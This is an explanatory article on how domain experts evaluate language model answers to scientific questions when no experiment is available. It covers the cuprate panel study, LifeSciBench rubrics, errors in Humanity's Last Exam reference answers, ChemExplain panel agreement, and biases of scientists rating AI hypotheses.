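# Evaluating language model answers to scientific questions with domain experts when no laboratory check is available

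## What experts can judge before an experiment is run

In expert evaluation, specialists judge a language model's answer to a scientific question, often before anyone has run the experiment that would settle it. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a large body of text and then train it further to answer questions.

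Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States, had an old result that his group could not explain. The group had briefly exposed human T cells, a kind of white blood cell, to 2-deoxy-D-glucose (2-DG), a drug that resembles glucose and blocks its use. Two weeks later, the cultures contained more Th17 cells, an inflammatory type of T cell, than untreated cultures. Unutmaz gave the data to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published the exchange in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.

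After 17 minutes the model proposed four mechanisms that were not mutually exclusive. In the first, 2-DG has the side effect of disrupting N-linked glycosylation, the process by which cells attach sugar chains to many of their proteins. One of those proteins is the receptor for interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling molecule. With defective sugar chains, less of the receptor reaches the cell surface, which weakens the IL-2 signal. Because that signal normally restrains Th17 development, more Th17 cells develop.

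Unutmaz wrote that this "made clear biological sense" and that his group had not thought of it. The model also suggested tests. The lab had already done one of them, adding the sugar mannose to restore glycosylation, and the result matched the prediction. But the lab had described that test in a preprint, which the model may have seen in training. The lab had not run two further tests, blocking glycosylation by other means and manipulating the IL-2 signal directly, and Unutmaz knew of no publication that reported them. The detailed answer convinced him, but he had no result to show whether its central claim, about IL-2, was true.

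Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, on the way to an answer. The published transcript of the T cell exchange records only how long that stage took. Elsewhere in the same collection, Sébastien Bubeck read the traces behind a mathematical proof to make sure the model had not found the result on the web. An experimental check, by contrast, is a laboratory or field result that shows whether an answer is true. For the IL-2 proposal, one check would be to supply extra IL-2 along with the drug. If a weak IL-2 signal causes the shift, the extra IL-2 should counteract it.

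Checks like this are often missing for practical reasons. Each run of the T cell experiment takes two weeks of cell growth before anyone can measure anything. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, notes that experimental validation "remains expensive and time-consuming" and finds a gap, across many sciences, between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. A model can list four mechanisms in minutes, and each needs its own experiments. Sometimes the necessary data do not exist yet. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analysed chemical levels in mouse brains and concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, not making them from scratch. The dataset held only snapshots, and ruling out production from scratch would take measurements of chemical flow over time, which nobody had made.

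### Three things a verdict can certify

An expert who approves an answer may mean that it agrees with published evidence, that its reasoning is sound, or that it is true. People easily treat one of these judgments as if it were another, and the IL-2 proposal shows why they should not.

Published evidence supports the proposal. The 2017 paper *Glycolysis and glutaminolysis cooperatively control T cell function* reports that T cells with less-branched sugar chains keep less IL-2 receptor on their surface, and that IL-2 suppresses Th17 development. The reasoning is also sound. Low glucose alone reproduced the effect only weakly, which counts against a simple energy shortage and suggests that 2-DG acts in some other way.

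The proposal could still be false. As the model itself suggested, 2-DG may slow the growth of other T cells more than that of Th17 cells. The Th17 share would then rise even if IL-2 played no part, while every published finding would still hold and the argument would contain no blunder. The mannose result implicates glycosylation but does not exclude this possibility, because T cells carry many glycosylated receptors, and the model named several besides the IL-2 receptor. If the shift persisted after IL-2 was added, the answer would be false even though its evidence and reasoning had passed review.

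Over a dozen papers had reported that tumour cells depend on an enzyme called MELK. Lowering MELK with RNA interference, a technique that destroys a gene's messenger molecules, slowed the cells. So did OTS167, a drug that binds MELK, and researchers had launched four clinical trials of it. In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) disabled the gene itself with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and all 13 cancer cell lines they tested kept growing. Cells with mutated MELK were also about as sensitive to the drug as before, so it must stop them in some other way. In one breast cancer line, halving growth took an average of 10 nanomolar of OTS167 with the gene intact and 11 with it mutated. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes a similar correction for the drug OTS964, which acts on the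 protein CDK11 rather than its reported target, PBK.

A reviewer in 2016 who approved the MELK explanation would have been reporting the literature accurately. But the papers disagreed about which stage of cell division MELK affects and which breast cancers need it, and several large screens for essential genes had not identified MELK as one. Many of the papers also relied on RNA interference, which often hits unintended genes, so they were not a dozen independent confirmations. A reviewer who had read widely could have become less confident in the explanation, but could not have settled whether it was correct.

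Even checking whether an answer agrees with the literature, the most modest judgment an expert can make, takes work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess model answers about papers they had written. The team sorted the errors into 20 patterns, then watched ten more scientists assess answers. These scientists readily caught wrong or incomplete answers, but they tended to miss subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they had the list of error patterns.

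Verdicts on plausibility have a different weakness in that they may reject very little. *Phenomenon-first problem formulation with language models in metal-organic frameworks* (2026) used two language models to judge 28 families of proposed mechanisms for a class of porous crystals against six criteria, including physical coherence and falsifiability. One model passed 27 and the other passed 26. They marked the rest as uncertain and rejected none. This is not direct evidence about human panels, but a screen that passes nearly everything does little to help a laboratory choose what to test first.

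### Three kinds of question

How much a verdict is worth also depends on the state of knowledge about the question.

Some questions have a settled answer, such as whether 2-DG interferes with the use of glucose. For these, the expert compares the model's answer with a reference answer that experts wrote or accepted as correct before grading. This is the closest that review comes to certifying truth without a new experiment, but the verdict is only as good as the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) warns that existing science benchmarks often contain incorrect answers as ground truth. For example, if a 2016 answer key had listed MELK as a cancer drug target, graders would have marked a sceptical model wrong.

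On other questions, the literature contains relevant but conflicting evidence. One example is whether 2-DG acts on T cells by disrupting glycosylation. In Unutmaz's lab, mannose almost completely reversed the rise in Th17 markers. *Physiologically Achievable Concentration of 2-Deoxy-D-Glucose Stimulates IFN-γ Secretion in Activated T Cells* (2024) examined a different effect of the drug, a rise in the immune signal interferon-gamma. Mannose only partly prevented that rise, and tunicamycin, another glycosylation blocker, did not produce it at all. Because the two labs measured different things, their results do not flatly contradict each other, and competent immunologists could weigh them differently. A reviewer who calls an answer to such a question "correct" means roughly that, on their reading, the evidence supports it better than the alternative.

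Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports by the Kosmos system and asked scientists to mark each one "Supported" or "Refuted". A statement counted as supported if the scientist could reproduce it from the data or find backing for it in the literature. The paper reports that 79.4% of the statements were "accurate", but going by the instructions, the scientists judged only whether the statements agreed with existing data and papers. The percentage was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together. These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. A proposed mechanism is usually an interpretation, so it belongs in the group with the lowest percentage, which is based on only about 19 statements.

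The remaining questions need new data. Whether weakened IL-2 signalling drives the Th17 shift is one of them, and an expert who endorses that answer is making a forecast. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such forecasts in *SciPredict*, using 405 prediction tasks from recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists working in their own subfields got about 20% right, but they were more accurate on outcomes they considered more predictable. They were right about 5% of the time when they rated an outcome as impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they rated it as very predictable. The 15 models in the study, the newest from late 2025, scored between 14% and 26%, and their own ratings of predictability were almost useless for judging which of their answers were right. However, the models did better on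 the tasks that experts considered predictable. An expert who cannot tell whether a model's prediction is true may therefore still be able to tell whether anyone could answer the question without running the experiment.

A single answer can contain established, disputed and untested claims. GPT-5 Pro's explanation combines a textbook fact about 2-DG with a disputed claim about glycosylation and an untested one about IL-2. One overall grade would hide these differences.

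### Correctness and specificity

Correctness is whether a claim is true. Without an experimental check, reviewers can judge only whether the claim fits existing evidence and follows by valid inference, so an expert panel's "correctness" score measures just that. Specificity is how far an answer makes claims about the particular system, conditions and mechanism in the question.

An answer can be correct without being useful. "2-DG changes the metabolism of T cells and so affects what they become" is almost certainly correct, but it would be no use to Unutmaz. The IL-2 proposal is worth testing because it names a receptor, a direction of change and a stage of the experiment. Those details also give it more ways to be wrong, so a reviewer who rewards only the absence of errors will favour the vague answer.

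Some rubrics, the written criteria and scales by which reviewers score an answer, rate accuracy and specificity separately. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes one from ALDbench, a set of questions about growing thin films of material by atomic layer deposition. Seven reviewers at PhD level scored the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Accuracy ran from 1 ("all made up") to 5 ("all correct"), and specificity from 1 ("too broad") to 5 ("targeted"), with separate scales for relevance and overall quality. Accuracy scores tended to be lower for more specific questions (p = 0.007), so a set of general questions would probably have produced higher scores.

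### Where expert review fits among other evaluations

ALDbench is part of EAIRA ("Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants"), a methodology from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. EAIRA divides evaluations into four classes.

| Class | Purpose | Problems | Who or what checks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Breadth of knowledge, basic reasoning | Fixed, with known answers | Software |
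| Open response | Depth of knowledge, planning, reasoning | Fixed, with known solutions | Software or human reviewers |
| Lab-style experiments | Help with all stages of research | One researcher's own problem, solved or unsolved | Experts, response by response |
| Field-style experiments | Trends and weaknesses across many users | Many researchers' own problems, solved or unsolved | Software that summarises human evaluations at scale |

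Expert review of untested answers belongs mostly to the lab-style class, though some of its methods, such as the ALDbench rubric, come from open response. The review is slow. The first three lab-style experiments at Argonne took about 20 hours of interaction and 100 prompts, and produced some 250 pages of tests and analysis. All three were on problems in parallel and distributed computing, and Cappello and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow problems limit how far the findings generalise.

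They chose one open problem, one whose solution had been public for more than two years, and one whose solution had appeared only months earlier, which they assumed many models had not yet trained on. Choosing a recent solution only partly worked, because Perplexity Pro, which has web search, found the paper online and earned top grades on several steps. Those grades were fair as a measure of usefulness, but they are weak evidence of whether the system could have worked out the design itself. The mannose test in the T cell case raises the same doubt.

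Field-style experiments cover more conversations, with less close reading of each. In November 2024, Argonne researchers held 180 recorded conversations with OpenAI's o1-preview about their own scientific problems, and half of the researchers rated its solutions strong or exceptional. These ratings reflect users' impressions of the session. A language model then scored 125 of the transcripts on 29 scientific criteria, but Cappello and colleagues say the scoring model's findings still need human validation.

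Researchers have three main methods for having experts read answers closely. A small question set, often between ten and a hundred questions, lets specialists study every answer in full, but the results have wide statistical uncertainty. In a preference comparison, reviewers say which of two or more answers to the same question is best, so they do not have to agree on what a score of 4 means. In step-by-step review, experts judge each step or claim separately. An immunologist reviewing GPT-5 Pro's answer this way could accept what the model wrote about 2-DG and glucose, flag the conflicting evidence on glycosylation, and mark the link to IL-2 as untested.

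## Choosing the questions and writing the grading criteria

Before experts can grade answers, someone has to choose the questions and decide what a good answer should contain. One well-documented example comes from the physics of superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance. Most superconduct only at extremely low temperatures. In 1986 physicists found that some cuprates, a family of copper-containing ceramics, do so at much higher temperatures (the record is about −140 °C), and they still disagree about why.

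In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues had cuprate specialists test six AI systems on the field's literature. The journal version appeared under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

### Sixty-seven questions about cuprates

A panel of twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, along with the answers they expected. Some questions have an agreed numerical answer, such as the chemical composition at which the electronic structure of one well-studied cuprate changes in a particular way. On others, the measurements conflict or physicists interpret them differently. One of these is about the evidence for a "quantum critical point", a phase transition at absolute zero that may explain some of the cuprates' odd behaviour. For that question, the panel listed ten findings that a full answer should mention.

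The team also built a library, starting with 15 review articles the specialists recommended. They collected the papers these reviews cite and added 28 recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into theory and experiment, and the team kept the 1,726 experimental ones.

Four of the six systems searched the web: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two, NotebookLM and a system the team built, answered from the library. NotebookLM is a Google product that works from documents the user supplies. The team's system could also retrieve figures. Both used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them.

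Nine experts graded the text of the answers, each taking a subset of the questions, without knowing which system had written which answer. They gave 2 (good), 1 (ok) or 0 (bad) on each of four criteria:

- balance, meaning that the answer presents several views where physicists disagree
- completeness, meaning that it leaves out no known experimental facts
- succinctness
- evidence, meaning that it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them

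Two experts also rated the relevance of images from the two systems that regularly supplied them. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, so that a harsh grader would not penalize some systems more than others.

The four criteria do not include correctness. Graders could mark an answer down for missing or weak evidence, but they had no separate scale for false statements. When asked about the symmetry of the paired electrons in cuprates, NotebookLM gave the answer that most of the evidence supports, but it also cited neutron scattering as evidence for a rival answer. Guo and colleagues point out that neutron scattering does not probe this symmetry and that none of the papers NotebookLM cited mention it. Under this rubric, how much such an error lowered the score depended on which criterion the grader thought it fell under.

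### How the six systems scored

NotebookLM had the highest scores for balance, completeness and evidence. Guo and colleagues show the average scores in a chart and the p-values for differences between systems in a table. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good, so a small value is evidence of a real difference.

| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Completeness | Succinctness | Evidence |
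|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| The team's own system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.25 | <0.001 |

Accounts of the succinctness scores conflict. Guo and colleagues describe NotebookLM as slightly better than the web systems, but in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who both worked on the study, call it the least succinct of the six systems.

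Guo and colleagues conclude that the two systems with the library outperformed the four that searched the web. The p-values support this for NotebookLM but much less for the team's own system. On the completeness criterion, the team's system did not differ detectably from any of the web systems (p = 0.14 to 0.62). On the balance criterion, it clearly beat only Perplexity and Claude. On the evidence criterion, it probably did worse than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, since it differed significantly from all three and NotebookLM's lead was far clearer over the team's system (p = 0.0000002) than over those three (p = 0.01 to 0.04).

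NotebookLM's instructions, as well as its library, may explain some of its lead. The team had told it to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental sources and write for a reader with a PhD in physics, and they describe no such instructions for the web systems. The graders scored answers for balance and experimental support, which these instructions encouraged. The panel had also chosen the review articles behind the library, so the two library systems worked from something close to the graders' own reading list.

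The experts' comments show what went wrong more clearly than the scores do. Many of the answers impressed them, and all six systems handled the question about chemical composition well. But the systems often missed relevant papers that did not use the words in the question. For example, the library systems overlooked papers in the library that reported experiments relevant to quantum critical points but did not mention the term. The systems also presented superseded findings as current. NotebookLM cited early evidence about one group of cuprates but not the later work that had revised it, although the library contained both. The web systems often relied on popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and they mixed speculation with accepted results.

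Figures were another weakness. One question asked about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that form in these superconductors in a magnetic field. The panel wanted a particular published image, from which a reader can measure a width of about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) using the scale bar. Neither of the systems that supplied images found it. The team's own system chose images largely by their captions and could not measure anything in them.

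The answers all date from December 2024. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is "not up to date" and explain that it is hard to get enough of such experts' time to repeat it for each new model. Panel members noticed that newer models wrote better text, but the team had the impression that these models still could not retrieve the right figures. The experts graded only first replies, and several reported that follow-up questions brought better answers.

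In June 2026, *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) reported that the best of five newer models passed 45.1% of text-only life science tasks but only 28.1% of those that came with files or web links. The files included spreadsheets and gene sequences as well as figures, so this is only indirect evidence that figures are still a problem.

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) also covers superconductivity, but with a different task. The team had a language model read nearly 18,000 highly cited papers and score each one's support for nine proposed mechanisms. In a check on 50 papers, rewording the instructions changed the scores little, and switching to a different model changed them most. The method is therefore fairly stable, but a specialist could still reject the scores it produces.

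### What to ask

The cuprate panel chose to test one field in depth rather than cover many. Experts who know a field thoroughly can notice when an answer leaves out a paper, which a general reader would not, but the results may not apply to other fields. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models* (2025), an international panel of experts graded answers to a small number of exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, but the paper warns against assuming it would in other fields.

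*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) tested models even more narrowly, on the literature about a single suspected link between a microbe and a cancer. The researchers chose this link because it was unconfirmed and the evidence conflicted, which they expected to be true of many links scientists would want to assess. However, one such case cannot show how the models would handle a link that is nearly certain or has hardly any evidence.

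Question writers also choose between settled and disputed questions. Settled questions are easier to grade, especially if they have short answers, but Google Research's *Evaluating progress of LLMs on scientific problem-solving* notes that short-answer and multiple-choice questions mostly test recall. Disputed questions are closer to what a researcher would want to ask, and they need a different kind of reference answer. Experts who disagree about what causes superconductivity in cuprates may still agree on which findings an answer should discuss and which views it should present, so the cuprate panel could grade answers to disputed questions.

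A question and its answer may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a correct reply may show only that the model has memorised the answer. The most direct safeguard is to write new questions, as *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics* (2023) did for a multiple-choice exam. But once questions are public, later models may be trained on them, so Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept some of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably memorised some of the answers.

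A newly written question can have an answer that is already published. Everything the cuprate panel wanted to see was in published papers, many of which could have been in a model's training data. This does little harm when testing how well a system knows the literature. It matters more when testing whether a model can work out a mechanism for itself, because the model may be repeating an explanation from its training data. Using very recent findings helps only if the model cannot look them up. Perplexity Pro looked them up in the Argonne experiments, and the models tested on LifeSciBench also had unrestricted access to the web.

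### Writing the criteria in advance

The cuprate panel used the same four criteria for every question. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI built with Tacit Labs, has a separate rubric for each of its 750 tasks. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Their rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task.

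In one task, the model receives data on gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. It must sort the measured spots into four groups, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend treatments. An answer earns 10 points for identifying two groups as tumour, 10 for recognising that none consists of immune cells, and 3 for naming the protein TROP2 as a possible target. It earns 6 for suggesting a particular drug, but only if it acknowledges that the drug is not yet an established treatment for this cancer. Some numerical criteria accept any value within a range, such as 80–90% of the non-tumour spots.

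The writers followed rules meant to make grading consistent. Each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader should be able to tell from the answer alone whether it meets the criterion. Criteria should rest on the task materials, accepted facts or expert consensus, and should not count the same thing twice. Reviewers then checked that the question asked for everything in the rubric, that the science was right, and that the task required more than looking something up. Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review. If a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts had to agree on an answer.

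The 90% rule makes the rubrics more reliable but limits what the test can cover. If specialists are evenly split over which of two mechanisms is right, a task whose rubric requires one of them cannot pass. It could pass only if the rubric asked for something the specialists agree on, such as an account of the conflicting evidence.

A separate group of 453 reviewers then rated the tasks. Nearly all (96.5%) agreed that the tasks had a sound basis in evidence or expert consensus, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected realistic work. These ratings support the choice of tasks, but they are weaker evidence that each reference answer is right, because judging that a task looks well grounded is easier than working out the answer independently.

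The main results give each model's average share of the available points and the percentage of tasks it passed by earning at least 70% of the points. An automated grader applied the rubrics.

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

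Liu and colleagues ask readers to keep in mind that GPT-Rosalind and the two other GPT models are OpenAI's own. The gap between the two columns comes from partly right answers. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. The models did relatively well at explaining findings and connecting laboratory evidence to patients. They did worst when they had to produce something exact, such as a DNA sequence or a chemical structure.

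In both the cuprate study and LifeSciBench, experts set out what a good answer should contain before anyone graded the models' answers. This helps mainly because a fluent answer can change a grader's idea of the right answer. Written criteria can also help graders notice mistakes, as the list of error patterns did for the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study.

A list of acceptable answers written in advance cannot give credit for something its writers did not think of. If Unutmaz's group had listed the acceptable explanations for their T cell result before consulting GPT-5 Pro, the model's IL-2 proposal would have received no credit. Graders who see the answers first can recognise a good answer they did not expect, but they are also easier to persuade. The cuprate study partly avoided the problem of a fixed list, because its four criteria did not name particular findings and the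 graders could add comments.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised it and offered prizes for good questions. Each question had to have one precise answer that a web search could not easily find, and the organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. Experts reviewed the submissions, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. A month after announcing the exam, Scale AI offered rewards to anyone who found serious errors in it.

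FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, noticed strange answers when it tried its own system on the exam. In 2025 it audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and its own literature-search tools. It found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the reference answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of these questions.

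One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. But scientists have made only about five atoms of it, calculations suggest that it would be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases do not count it as terrestrial matter. Another is how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring immediate use for ampoules, and an independent expert agreed.

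The Decoder went slightly further than the audit when it headlined its article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, counting every answer that conflicts with the literature as wrong or misleading. Published papers can also be wrong, as the MELK papers were. But the exam's rules called for objectively correct answers, and an answer that peer-reviewed evidence contradicts is hard to defend by that standard.

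The organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded in a September 2025 revision of their paper. They had experts re-examine a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%, which they described as normal for difficult, expert-written tests. They reported that the rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. Even 18% is large, because if all the disputed answers were wrong, someone who knew every correct answer would score only about 82% on these questions, or 71% by FutureHouse's figure.

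FutureHouse blamed the rule that questions were accepted only if models failed them. Such a rule can concentrate errors. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the models miss 20% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps those 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly does not match the wrong reference. The faulty share rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the questions kept (50 out of 240). More generally, if a share *e* of the submissions are faulty and the models miss a share *m* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is about *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*m*). Better models miss fewer sound questions, so *m* is smaller and the faulty share is larger.

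Because the organisers had already removed the questions that earlier models could answer, a low score on the remaining questions does not show that a model is generally poor at chemistry.

The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to any test after the results are in. LifeSciBench has 171 tasks that none of the five models passed, which Liu and colleagues interpret as room for improvement. Most of these tasks may be hard, but if any of the rubrics contain serious errors, they are most likely to be among these. An expert who reread these tasks would be more likely to find mistakes than one who checked the same number at random. FutureHouse took a similar approach to repairing the exam and released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks.

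## Choosing the experts and measuring how far they agree

Even with good questions and criteria, an evaluation needs competent people to judge the answers. A specialist can be an expert on only some of the questions in a test, even when all of them come from one science. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) showed how large this difference in expertise can be among chemists.

### Eight chemists and 600 questions

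ChemExplain contains 1,180 multiple-choice questions based on published papers. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect, such as high durability, and offers four explanations, each attributing the effect to a different part of the structure. The labelled answer is the source paper's explanation. Eight chemists (five faculty members and three PhD-level or postdoctoral researchers) answered the same 600 questions without seeing the papers.

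Their scores averaged 73.3% and ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%, but at least five of the eight chose the labelled answer on 94.0% of the questions.

| Chemists who chose the labelled answer | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 50 |
| 7 of 8 | 100 |
| 6 of 8 | 210 |
| 5 of 8 | 204 |
| 4 or fewer | 36 |

Both percentages can be true because the chemists tended to miss different questions. On 99.7% of the questions, the labelled answer received more votes than any other option, so a vote among the eight chemists would have scored almost 20 percentage points higher than the best individual. On 321 of the 414 questions that two or three chemists missed, they did not all pick the same wrong option. Random picks among the three wrong options would produce almost exactly that number. If one of the wrong options had been as good an explanation as the labelled answer, more chemists would probably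 have chosen it.

Differences in specialism probably helped the panel too. If each of the eight members had had a 73.3% chance of being right on every question, at least five would have been right on only about 86% of the questions. The figure of 94% makes sense if most questions fell within the specialism of some members and outside that of others.

Chen and colleagues looked closely at one of the eight, a faculty member with more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry. As he worked, he marked the questions that lay outside his own research area. He got 94.1% right on the 340 questions inside it and 42.3% on the 260 outside it, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 70.6% right on the first group and 84.6% on the second, so on the second group he would have been judging a model that was right twice as often as he was. He may have marked some questions as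 outside his area because he found them hard, so these figures may overstate the gap in his knowledge.

"Eight chemists" is therefore a poor description of a panel's competence. Researchers can ask reviewers to flag questions outside their field, as this chemist did, or match reviewers to questions in advance. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* used matching. It had seven specialists in fields such as virology and oncology, and assigned three of them to each of 24 papers according to their training and interests. One trainee with a background in biostatistics handled simpler tasks, such as recording where a paper had appeared.

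### Scientists who rated ideas drawn from their own papers

The best-matched expert for a question is the person who knows most about it, and that is often the person who wrote the paper on it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey based on this idea. The survey is also the largest source of evidence on how expert raters behave.

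The team started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the background and central puzzle from each one, leaving out the authors' own hypothesis. In one example, the puzzle is why groups whose members are all liable if one defaults repay small loans more reliably than individual borrowers do, and the human hypothesis is that the members monitor one another. The team gave the background and puzzle to 26 language models, which proposed their own hypotheses. An author of each preprint then rated five of these, chosen to differ as much as possible, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness to adopt them.

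The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part, or about 6%. Only 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings that the team analysed. The other 22.1% dropped out or failed one of several checks:

- Participants had to answer three practice questions correctly. One asked whether it is more probable that exercise reduces heart disease or that two litres of soda a day improve memory.
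- The team discarded ratings from authors who did not remember their paper well.
- It also discarded responses that took under two minutes and gave every idea the same rating. The average participant took about 15 minutes.

These checks remove careless raters, but the practice questions are far too easy to show who can judge a new hypothesis.

The response rate was only 6%, so the scientists who replied may differ from those who did not. The two groups were closely matched in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, and their mix of research topics was nearly the same. The team had no comparison of their attitudes to AI, which could easily affect both the decision to reply and the ratings. Some scientists responded to the invitations with angry messages, and others offered to collaborate.

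Bao and colleagues then estimated what made a scientist more willing to adopt an idea. Each row below gives the effect of one change with the others held constant.

| Change | Effect on willingness to adopt (points) |
|---|---|
| Probability rating one point higher | +0.31 |
| Feasibility rating one point higher | +0.13 |
| Novelty rating one point higher | +0.12 |
| Similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis higher by 0.1 | +0.13 |
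| Scientist among the most cited in the field, not the least | −0.16 |
| Scientist in medicine, not social science | +0.23 |

Similarity here is a software measure of how close two texts are in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Scientists rated ideas similar to their own as more probable and feasible but less novel, and they were more willing to adopt them even after the analysis controlled for those ratings.

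This is probably partly a bias, as Bao and colleagues treat it, but these scientists had also already studied the question. If a model proposed something close to a hypothesis that a scientist's own data supported, a high probability rating reflected knowledge. Participants were also told that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", which encourages higher ratings for familiar ideas. Neither prior knowledge nor the instructions can as easily explain the preference that remains after accounting for the ratings.

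Seniority has a statistically clear but small effect on willingness to adopt an idea. Moving from the least to the most cited scientists in a field lowers willingness by about as much as a half-point drop in the probability rating. Most of this effect comes from the social sciences, where the difference is 0.51 points, compared with 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine. Once the analysis allows for this, the differences between fields disappear. Senior scientists rated the ideas as no less novel, feasible or probable than junior scientists did, but were less willing to adopt them. The reviewers' seniority may therefore matter little in a study that asks whether an answer is plausible, but a study that asks whether they would pursue the idea should record it.

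Social scientists also rated the models' ideas lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in other fields did. Bao and colleagues conclude that senior social scientists' scepticism is justified, because the models do worst in fields with many competing interpretations. That may be right, but the evidence is social scientists' own ratings, which would also be lower if social scientists simply marked harder.

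### Should the author of a question grade the answers?

An author can notice omissions that other readers would miss. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of answers about scientists' own papers, one question was how a team had tested a microphone array before using it. The model described a real test, but the scientist who had written the paper saw that the answer left out an earlier, more important one, from which the team had learned most of what it needed to improve the array. The developer of the question-answering system noted only that the same answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. Another scientist in the study worried that readers who did not know a paper well could not tell when an answer had ignored an entire section.

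However, authors have a stake in the answer. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that authors will favour explanations like their own, and an author of one of the papers on the MELK cancer target would have had reason to mark down a sceptical answer. Authors also know what they meant to ask, so they can miss an ambiguity in the wording. One scientist in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study realised that an unexpected answer might have been a fair response to the question as written. Usually only one author of a paper is available to grade. Each idea in Bao and colleagues' survey had a single rater, so the 25,139 sets of ratings do not measure how often two scientists would have agreed about the same idea.

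The case for having a paper's author judge an answer is strongest when the answer concerns what the author did or found, and weakest when it offers a rival to the author's explanation. Unutmaz, who judged GPT-5 Pro's proposal about T cells, knew his laboratory's data better than any outsider, but he had also asked the question, and the published account gives no second immunologist's verdict. ChemExplain separated the roles of author and outsider by taking its answers from the source papers and having chemists who had not seen those papers test whether a knowledgeable outsider would reach the same answers.

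### What experts check when they review

Knowing a subject well does not guarantee a thorough review. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists who had 10 to 45 years of research experience and had each written questions about three of their own papers. In the first part of a two-hour session, the scientists commented freely on the answers. In the second, they used the list of error patterns, phrased as 34 questions.

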